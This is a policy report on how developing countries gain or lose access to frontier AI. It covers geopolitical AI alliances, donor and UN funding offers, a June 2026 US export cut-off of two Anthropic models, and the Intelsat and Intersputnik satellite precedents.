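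Kazakhstan is the only member of both WAICO and Pax Silica. If states had joined the two at random, about five would be in both. Much of the gap reflects older loyalties, because Japan was never going to join a Chinese-led organisation and Washington was never going to admit Iran. Still, if hedging meant joining both groups, more countries should have done it by now, especially as none has yet been punished for it.

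But a country can hedge without joining anything. Singapore is in Pax Silica and built a national model on Alibaba's Qwen. Indonesia is in WAICO and wants American chips for its data centres. Many of the 121 states in the bottom row probably buy from both the United States and China already and see no benefit in signing with either. Uzbekistan, which is known to have signed only with Beijing, is hedging as much as Kazakhstan, which has signed everything.

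## European, United Nations and Indian offers

European governments, the United Nations, India and a few large companies offer countries money, training and computing power for AI without asking them to join an American or Chinese grouping such as Pax Silica or WAICO. Most of the sums are small, and some of the largest are only targets.

The European donors are not neutral. Britain helped to found Pax Silica, and Tanner and colleagues record that the European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined it in June 2026, along with Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. But a Tanzanian university can take British money without Tanzania signing anything.

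### European programmes

Britain's AI for Development programme pays researchers in Africa and Asia to build their own AI expertise. According to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review by Britain's foreign ministry, the current phase has £63.6 million to spend by March 2029. Britain provides £53 million and Canada's International Development Research Centre the rest. By April 2025 the programme had set up 12 AI labs at public universities in 11 African countries, as well as three policy hubs. The two funders choose which projects to support, and local researchers run them.

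The ministry gave the programme an A+ for its first year, which the funders spent mostly setting it up. According to the review, 1,100 people benefited from the programme's innovations, exactly the target. These were tools funded in an earlier phase, mostly chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, so the figure is a poor guide to what the labs will achieve.

The programme has had more effect on policy. Researchers it funded helped draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa. One could reasonably suspect Britain of using training to spread its own approach to governing AI, as Basu suspects China of doing. There is less reason for suspicion here because local academics did the drafting, but London and Ottawa still chose which academics to fund.

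The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (February 2026) announced three more projects: a computing hub at the University of Cape Town, an observatory on responsible AI for South and South-East Asia, and support for a hub that aims to make AI work in 40 African languages. The government now puts its total contribution at £58 million. The Cape Town hub would probably help most, because few African researchers have computing power, but the announcement doesn't give its size.

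It is unclear how long the money will last. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, reports that Britain has cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56% from its 2024/25 level, and that its new development policy does not list digital technology as a priority. The ministry's technology directorate has £70 million for three years, and Vota could not establish whether that sum has to cover the AI programme. The American aid agency USAID had also agreed to co-fund a computing project with the programme before Washington restructured the agency. A donor can still withdraw aid, though this takes longer than withdrawing access to a hosted model.

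Current AI, a foundation backed by France, has more money. Fortune (2025) reported that the foundation started in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, the philanthropist Pierre Omidyar's AI Collaborative and a group of other countries, companies and charities. It hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Seventeen months later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, still reported $400 million committed, so fundraising seems to have gone slowly.

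The foundation makes grants for public-interest projects and is building a free alternative to the large companies' models, even though its backers include Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Developing countries could use whatever it produces, but the foundation does not exist mainly for them.

Italy hosts the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the hub to serve Africa, according to *UNDP Launches AI Hub in Rome to Accelerate Africa’s Sustainable Development* (2025), a notice from the Washington think tank CGD. The European Union's biggest AI announcement, in early 2025, was €200 billion of investment, mostly for Europe's own industry.

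### Development banks and companies

The African Development Bank and UNDP launched a much larger programme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026. eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) reports that the sponsors hope to "mobilise" up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035. Mobilising money mostly means persuading others to lend or invest it. The two targets imply a cost of $250 a job, which is hard to believe. Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026) reports that the sponsors began implementing the initiative in October, starting with five countries.

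Microsoft has pledged five times as much, $50 billion for the Global South by 2030. This is largely a business investment. If Microsoft builds a data centre in Nairobi, it will own the centre and charge Kenyan customers to use it. They might well get faster and cheaper service than they have now, but it would still be hosted access, and Microsoft would decide what to offer there, within the limits of American law.

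### The proposed UN fund

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been fairly sceptical of such announcements. In his report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), he pointed out that several sponsors had not identified a source of funding. The announcements he listed included a $60 billion fund that an African AI summit had resolved to create earlier that year. He warned that even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

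Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. He sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable power and internet connections, hardly any experts and usually no national AI strategy. Those in tier 4 develop their own large models. The fund would try to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. A tier 1 country has some computing power in its universities or ministries, a few trained people and some pilot projects.

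The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small islands. If the fund divided its money evenly among them, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That would not pay for a large data centre, but it should comfortably pay for the two servers that can run Kimi K3 and for people to look after them. The fund could therefore make open-weight models useful to countries that can download them today but can't run them.

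Recipient countries would have some influence over the money. Guterres suggested a steering committee of donors, UN agencies, recipient countries and others, with independent experts to assess proposals. One of his models was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and whose board includes governments that receive its grants.

His ideas for raising money are more speculative. Technology platforms might donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. A similar charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Creditor governments might also cancel debts if the debtor spends the same amount on AI. Zambia might be interested, although a government short of cash might prefer to spend the savings on something else.

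In February 2026 Guterres told the AI summit in India that the fund's target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations text of his speech. By early December there was no public sign that anyone had pledged money or that the fund had opened. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so the fund will need a new advocate.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

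The UN has made more progress with discussion than with money. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting was open to all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office.

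The consultations lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The ranking shows only which concern governments put first, so they may still care about safety. The published summary also doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones. A plausible explanation is that a health ministry with almost no AI has little to make safe yet, while many of the other groups study or build the most advanced systems. The owners of a superhuman advisor could test it very carefully and still disappoint most governments by not helping them use it.

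The two chairs of the Geneva meeting wrote a summary, but the meeting made no binding decisions. The chairs found agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two weeks later, Tanner and colleagues held a discussion among AI policy specialists, several of whom thought the Dialogue had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract.

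The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's scientific panel will last longer, but its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. Governments therefore have to decide for themselves how to respond to its findings, and they may soon lose the forum where they could do so together.

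The AI for Good Global Commission is much smaller and includes people who run AI companies. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the International Telecommunication Union launched it on 2 July 2026. It has about 44 members, including the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, it made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. This is sensible, but it mostly concerns cables and phone masts.

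### India's summit and cooperation among developing countries

India held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit in the global series to take place in a developing country. The summit's declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, promoted wider access to basic AI resources through a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The charter is voluntary and does not oblige any government to supply chips, models or training places, which probably explains why both rivals could endorse the declaration.

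India has done more about access at home. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article written just before the summit, describes a public pool of about 18,000 AI processors. Private companies own and run the machines, while the government pays for access and decides who may use them and at what price. Indian start-ups and researchers get subsidies of up to 40%, and start-ups that build foundation models pay nothing. In return, the government takes a stake of roughly 2% to 4% in the companies it helps.

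The pool serves Indian users. Sharma and Munga would like India to share what it has learned with African governments, and suggest that groups of African countries adapt the arrangement by pooling their money. Few of these countries could copy it alone, since India has a large budget, many engineers and a market that suppliers don't want to lose.

They argue that developing countries should cooperate because they face similar problems, such as scattered data and too few processors, and so can borrow one another's solutions more easily than those of rich countries. Past cooperation has had mixed results. From the 1970s, Brazil taught farming methods from its own savannah to countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Harvests improved in some regions, but some of the methods damaged soils and strained water supplies. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to develop versions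 that used less water. An Indian project that linked African universities and hospitals with Indian ones had moderate success but suffered from delays and bureaucracy.

Some of the AI projects are already working. South Africa's national computing centre serves researchers across southern Africa, including Zambia, so not every country in the region needs a supercomputer. In Latin America, more than thirty institutions have contributed data to a shared language model, LatAm-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre coordinates. Contributors keep ownership of their data and license it for agreed uses. The project has collected over eight terabytes of data, including material in Quechua and Mapudungun.

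Neither India nor Chile has a frontier model to share. Such cooperation can help countries get more out of modest computing power and data, and can produce a model that works in Mapudungun. The cooperation would not have helped much in a debt negotiation against creditors who had a superhuman advisor.

### What the sums would buy

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which takes its figures from company filings, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $76 million an hour. At that rate, the four companies would spend an amount equal to the five-year budget of Britain's programme in about an hour.

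| Offer | Who decides how to spend it | Sum | Status in late 2026 | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development | Britain and Canada | £63.6 million | Running until March 2029 | About an hour |
| Current AI | The foundation | $400 million | Building public AI | About 5 hours |
| Global Fund for AI | A committee that includes recipients | $3 billion | Proposed, no known pledges | About 40 hours |
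| AI 10 Billion | African Development Bank and UNDP | Up to $10 billion | Starting in five countries | 5 to 6 days |
| Microsoft's pledge | Microsoft | $50 billion | Due by 2030 | About 4 weeks |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the companies' filings don't separate AI from other computing and much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers. A single training run costs far less than these companies spend in a year, so $3 billion could probably pay for one. But a developer also needs researchers, a supply of chips and the money to train a replacement a few months later. No sponsor in the table proposes to fund all this for developing countries, and for most of those countries it would be a poor use of the money. A tier 0 country gains more from reliable electricity and twenty trained officials than from a small share in a model that will soon be out of date.

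### A say over a frontier model

None of these offers gives a developing country a vote on how a company trains, tests or releases a frontier model. The AI for Good Global Commission comes closest, because the president of Namibia can complain directly to a co-founder of Anthropic, but Anthropic has no known duty to act on the complaint. LatAm-GPT's contributors have much more control, since each decides how the project may use the data it contributes, but their model is not at the frontier.

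India's pool of processors suggests one way for outsiders to gain some control over an advisor without owning it. A group of African states could pay the owners for a fixed share of the advisor's capacity and decide among themselves who may use it. A member such as Zambia would not have to ask a Western government for an account. But the group could not change the advisor's safeguards or find out what its owners had trained it to avoid, and the owners could still switch it off. The group would also need enough money or bargaining power to get a contract.

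Developing countries are asking for more than this. In September 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She also objected to standards written without enough input from them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the same session, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN in 2026, compared with five in 2022.

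Several governments that benefit from these offers have also joined WAICO, which is led by China. Ethiopia and Tanzania host labs under the British and Canadian programme, and Togo's leader sits on the AI for Good Global Commission. All three countries signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, when they already had Western or UN offers. This is some evidence against the idea that states turn to a rival only when others shut them out. It isn't strong evidence, because a university lab is a small benefit, a seat on the commission gives no known power over any model, and Britain never asked Ethiopia or Tanzania to choose between its programme and WAICO.

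## The 18-day cut-off of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from two of the most capable AI models in the world. This is the closest real case to a Western consortium denying outsiders access to a superhuman advisor, though a slightly odd one because Americans lost access too.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Any customer could use Fable 5, which refused a wide range of requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix security flaws.

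Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), a Nigerian site that republished a Bloomberg report. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed online, so a programmer in Nairobi could go back to the Claude model she had used the week before.

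On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened it worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing them with the government on 30 June.

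As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

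Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export without first writing a general rule. He relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The firm knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner in the world.

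The department also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. When a customer in Lima asks Claude a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no underlying technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

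American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A French engineer in San Francisco therefore counted as a foreign user, even if she worked for Anthropic. The company knew its customers' email addresses and rough locations but not their citizenship, and the order took effect at once, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

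R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls compliance by any other means completely impossible. That was probably true at short notice on a Friday evening, but banks routinely check passports, and Anthropic could presumably have done the same with a few months' notice. The owners of an advisor would have time to build such checks before they opened it. They could then exclude Zambians without inconveniencing Americans, so they would face much less pressure at home to relent than Lutnick did.

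### The security case

Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. An administration official said that the government first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter only when that failed. According to *Scoop*, Axios' first report on the order, the official expected the models to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Sobhan adds that the administration feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere.

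This is a respectable argument. A model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them helps attackers most in its first weeks, and a short delay does far less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. Officials who had heard a worrying report from a serious company could not easily judge in an afternoon how important the report was.

Anthropic judged the reported problem to be minor. In its tests, older and weaker models, including one with open weights, could do what the report described. It still tightened Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but if this is true, the order added very little security.

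The order also weakened security. Foreign specialists lost access to Mythos 5, which they had used to protect their own systems, and more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, as PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported. Americans were exposed too, since an unrepaired flaw in a European bank can spread losses to American ones.

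The failed request for a pause suggests that officials mainly wanted the models off the market, and that export law was the fastest way to do it. They may not have been targeting foreigners on 12 June. By 26 June, though, the government was choosing who could regain access, and it chose American organisations first.

### Tiers of countries and lists of partners

The US government had tried a more orderly way of rationing AI eighteen months earlier. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy them almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Brazil and nearly all of Africa, faced a standard limit of roughly 50,000 top processors per country through 2027, not counting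 small orders.

The limit would have mattered to India, but Zambia would not have come close to reaching it. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not the use of hosted models. In May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The licence rule of November 2026 partly brings back sorting by country. It names Brazil and four Asian states, and adds restrictions aimed at companies from the more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

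Three days after the cut-off, delegates at the G7 summit of large rich democracies in Evian, France, discussed with Lutnick whether a limited number of "trusted partners" could use the best American models despite the ban. A diplomat told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

It is unclear whose idea this was. The Washington think tank CEPA says Lutnick pitched it, while The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that allied representatives raised it with him. The difference matters a little because if Lutnick proposed it, Washington was already planning to ration access among its allies. If the allies proposed it, they were asking to be on a list after criticising America's power to draw one up.

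Washington has since built something similar for companies. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government had begun deciding which organisations could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. A White House official denied this and called the companies' cooperation voluntary, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC report. The rules were still unpublished in October, and one of the unknowns Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* was whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

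The Diffusion Rule's written terms were harsher, but a minister in Accra could read them, find Ghana's tier and complain. A list of trusted partners can be more generous and still leave him worse off, because he doesn't know what would get Ghana added or removed.

### Different versions of the same model

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that countries will eventually receive different versions of the same American model. Japan might get one nearly as good as the American version, after a short delay. Another country might get a weaker one with fewer tools, closer monitoring and less protection against sudden withdrawal. Everyone would still have ordinary AI, and access would differ only near the frontier.

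Arms sales offer a precedent. The United States never exported its F-22 fighter, but it sells many allies the F-35. But the owner of a hosted model can make it weaker or stronger at any time, whereas an aircraft changes little after delivery.

The technical part of the prediction has already come true. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards, so developers don't have to train a second model to sell a limited one. The political part has less support. Anthropic originally divided the two versions by the user's purpose and trustworthiness, and on 1 July it restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. American companies also need foreign revenue to pay for their next models, and they can't weaken an export version too far, since nobody would pay for a model worse than the Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download.

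If access to an advisor were restricted this way, the excluded country might not notice. Zambia would have an account, and the advisor would answer every question about its debt, but Zambia's creditors would get better answers from the same advisor. Zambia's negotiators could end up more confident than if they had no advisor, and if the government didn't know it had been shut out, it would have no reason to look for a rival advisor.

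### What governments said and what they did

Within two days of the cut-off, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers, Fortune (2026) reported. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Several European politicians spoke of a "kill switch". The European Union had particular reason to be embarrassed, because Anthropic had offered it Mythos after weeks of negotiation and withdrew it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

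They mostly continued to seek AI from American companies. The National (2026) reported that European leaders lobbied for renewed access at Evian, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called sharing the technology a matter of "mutual interest". Austria's digital minister, Alexander Pröll, urged EU states to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Japan suggested that it might turn instead to OpenAI, another American company, for help with cyber defence.

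Europe's plans for more independence predate the cut-off. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes a European package for chips, cloud computing and AI, aiming for €422 billion of investment over ten years. The Commission published it on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, and had not confirmed who would pay. The episode may have helped the package's supporters, but that is harder to measure.

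Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, made a proposal that resembled a rival consortium, in which the EU would pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. These are all rich, so Zambia would be left out of this one too unless the members chose to admit poorer states.

Official reactions from developing countries are much harder to find. The leaders of Brazil, India and Kenya were at Evian that week, but reports of the trusted-partner talks mention only what Europeans and Americans wanted. Brazil and India then continued their existing policies. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement a month later, and India, which had joined Pax Silica in February, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

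These governments may have been silent because they had lost little. Project Glasswing had given an earlier Mythos model to institutions in only about 15 countries, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), so most developing countries had never had the strongest version. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, at $50 for a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 English words. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 for the same amount. A hospital in Dar es Salaam, for example, was unlikely to have built anything on Fable 5 by Friday. An Uzbek presidential aide who spoke about AI that August still wanted American models as well as Chinese ones.

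### Did customers move?

The best figures on customers come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculated each developer's weekly share of the text sent through OpenRouter. The last column below is the sum of its figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week of June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | Five Chinese developers together |
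|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June (release and cut-off) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The post concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. But the five Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly after the cut-off, which suggests that much of Z.ai's gain came from its Chinese competitors. The combined share of developers outside the post's table rose from almost nothing to about 5%. Some of them may be Chinese, so a small net move towards China is possible.

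Z.ai also launched GLM-5.2 within days of the cut-off, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. A cheap and capable new model would have gained users without the cut-off. The starting point of zero is also doubtful, because the post's daily figures show an older GLM model handling nearly 2% of the traffic in early June.

Anthropic's losses look smaller in absolute terms, because total weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion during the month. On these figures, Anthropic handled about a fifth more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before it released Fable 5. It lost the extra business that the new model had begun to bring in, but there is little sign that it lost many existing customers.

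Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter well before the cut-off. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, cites CNBC's finding that they had held at least 30% of business use on the platform every week since 8 February, mainly because of their price. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and many shop around, so they should react faster than a ministry with a three-year contract. The shares also don't show which countries the customers are in.

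Other signs that customers moved to rival developers are weaker still. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a surge of enquiries, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, but enquiries may not lead to sales, and Cohere had a commercial interest in publicising them. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the cut-off, but this shows what investors expected customers to do rather than what customers did.

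### An advertisement for alternatives

Critics in Washington worried more about later sales than about June's. R Street calls the order an effective advertisement for countries to build their own AI or find other partners, because it proved that the United States could cut them off without giving reasons. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the order made the strategy behind the American AI Exports Program irrelevant. A White House spokesman replied that the government was balancing innovation against national security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same article, thought the order might be a one-off.

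Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed how American intelligence collected foreigners' data from internet companies. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary at the time, recalls that the Obama administration made real reforms but Europeans remained distrustful, and the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on sending data to America.

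The comparison supports the critics on distrust, but much less on purchases. Thirteen years after Snowden, the EU still relies on foreign suppliers for about 70% of its cloud computing, according to figures Nolan cites, and American companies dominate the market. Europeans resented this dependence but kept buying because the alternatives were worse. AI has better alternatives, since an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier is free to download. But a superhuman advisor might have no close substitute, and buyers would then be more likely to stay despite their distrust, as Europeans did after Snowden.

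The cut-off was also too short to show what lasting exclusion would do. Most organisations can wait three weeks, especially when the company keeps promising to restore the service. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on the first day, and by the fifth day the G7 was discussing ways around it. A government that expected to be shut out of an advisor for ten years would have far more reason to pay for a rival.

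WAICO was founded two weeks after Fable 5 returned, but China had proposed the organisation the year before, so its founding is not a test of the effect of exclusion either. The order also treated all countries alike, so it can't show whether exclusion makes a state more likely to join. Ethiopia, which signed, and Britain, which did not, lost Fable 5 on the same evening and got it back on the same day.

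## Two precedents: satellite communications and Covid-19 vaccines

With both satellite communications and Covid-19 vaccines, a few rich states controlled something that others needed, and a rival supplier offered it on different terms. Governments had much longer to react in these cases than they did to the cut-off of June 2026.

### Intelsat's American majority

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a world network alone. It preferred partners, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a system imposed by one country would have spoiled. Washington also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network for rich countries only.

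In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European governments set up Intelsat, a jointly owned satellite network, under interim agreements. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of each country's international telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gives the United States 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, probably by swapping two digits.) Comsat, a private American company, held the American quota and managed the system.

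The American representative could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed another 12.5 percentage points of support. If members disagreed for 60 days over certain decisions about the first satellites, the extra support required fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

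Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes between them, and nearly all of Africa, Asia and Latin America had to share that 17%. Existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%. The United States had kept developing countries out of the negotiations because it expected them to ask for one vote per country. Many joined anyway, including Algeria, Ethiopia, Ghana, India and Indonesia, which are all among the parties in UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964).

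### The renegotiation

In the early 1960s, European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they settled for the best terms they could get. The way contracts were awarded probably added to their discontent. The treaty spread work among members only when bids were comparable in price and quality, and Pelton (2025) recalls that Intelsat's satellites came from American manufacturers such as Hughes Aircraft and TRW.

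The Europeans did get a promise to renegotiate. The treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and an international conference within three months of the report. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then. Washington agreed to renegotiate because it cared most about the early technical choices, which it would control.

The talks began in February 1969 and ended in May 1971. Governments could sign the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) from that August, and it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended Comsat's role as manager by 1979. It also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had disallowed.

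Every government, including Ethiopia's, now had one vote in a new Assembly. But the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), an intelligence memorandum written before the agreement took effect, describes the Assembly's powers as mainly advisory. The important decisions stayed with a Board of Governors, where votes still depended on investment and use.

### Intersputnik's equal votes

The Soviet Union received an invitation to join Intelsat in 1964 but did not join. It would have had 0.5% of the votes. According to the CIA, Moscow objected to the weighted voting and to the aim of a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own satellites. It also objected to requiring members to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, because this shut out China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. The Soviet Union's complaints on its own behalf were about control, not access, much like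 the complaint WAICO's sponsors make most often about AI.

The Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik to its allies in April 1967. In August 1968 it presented the United Nations with a draft agreement that offered every country an equal vote. That same month, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the draft's sponsors. Nine communist states signed the final agreement in November 1971.

The equality was mostly formal. Members such as Mongolia had a vote, but only the Soviet Union had the rockets and satellites, so the CIA expected it to decide anything important.

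| | Intelsat | Intersputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | By investment and use; the American share was 61% at first and at most 40% from 1973 | One vote per member |
| Members in 1972 | 83 | 9 |
| Members in the mid-1980s | 108 | 14 |
| Satellites in 1972 | 7 in working order | A prototype under test |
| Price of an hour of television in 1981 | 6,400 gold francs | 2,400 gold francs |

The prices are calculated from the per-minute rates in Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication* and are given in a currency unit then used for international telecommunications. Traffic is harder to compare. Downing reports that Intersputnik could carry four to eight hours of television a day, but found no published account of its telephone traffic. Intelsat had a large and growing telephone and data business. RAND, an American research organisation, found that Intelsat's full-time circuits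 increased by about 25% in 1980, though growth slowed soon afterwards. Intelsat also served nearly 170 countries, including about sixty that were not members.

### Why Intersputnik stayed small

Intelsat's concessions can't explain why most countries chose it, because it already had 83 members by May 1972, nine months before the new terms took effect, when the United States still held a majority. The promise of renegotiation may have reassured some of them, but many governments evidently accepted a tiny share of the votes in return for a working telephone link. This counts against the idea that giving developing countries accounts without votes would lead them to look for a rival to a Western advisor, at least if the advisor were good and the accounts dependable.

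Intersputnik's weaker service better explains the first decade. CIA's *Recent Trends in Soviet Satellite Communications* (1970) describes Soviet technology as advancing much more slowly than Intelsat's. Soviet satellites also followed long, looping orbits that covered only the northern hemisphere well. To serve most of Africa, Asia and South America, Moscow needed satellites that stayed above one point on the equator. A government in Ghana would have had the equal vote but very little service.

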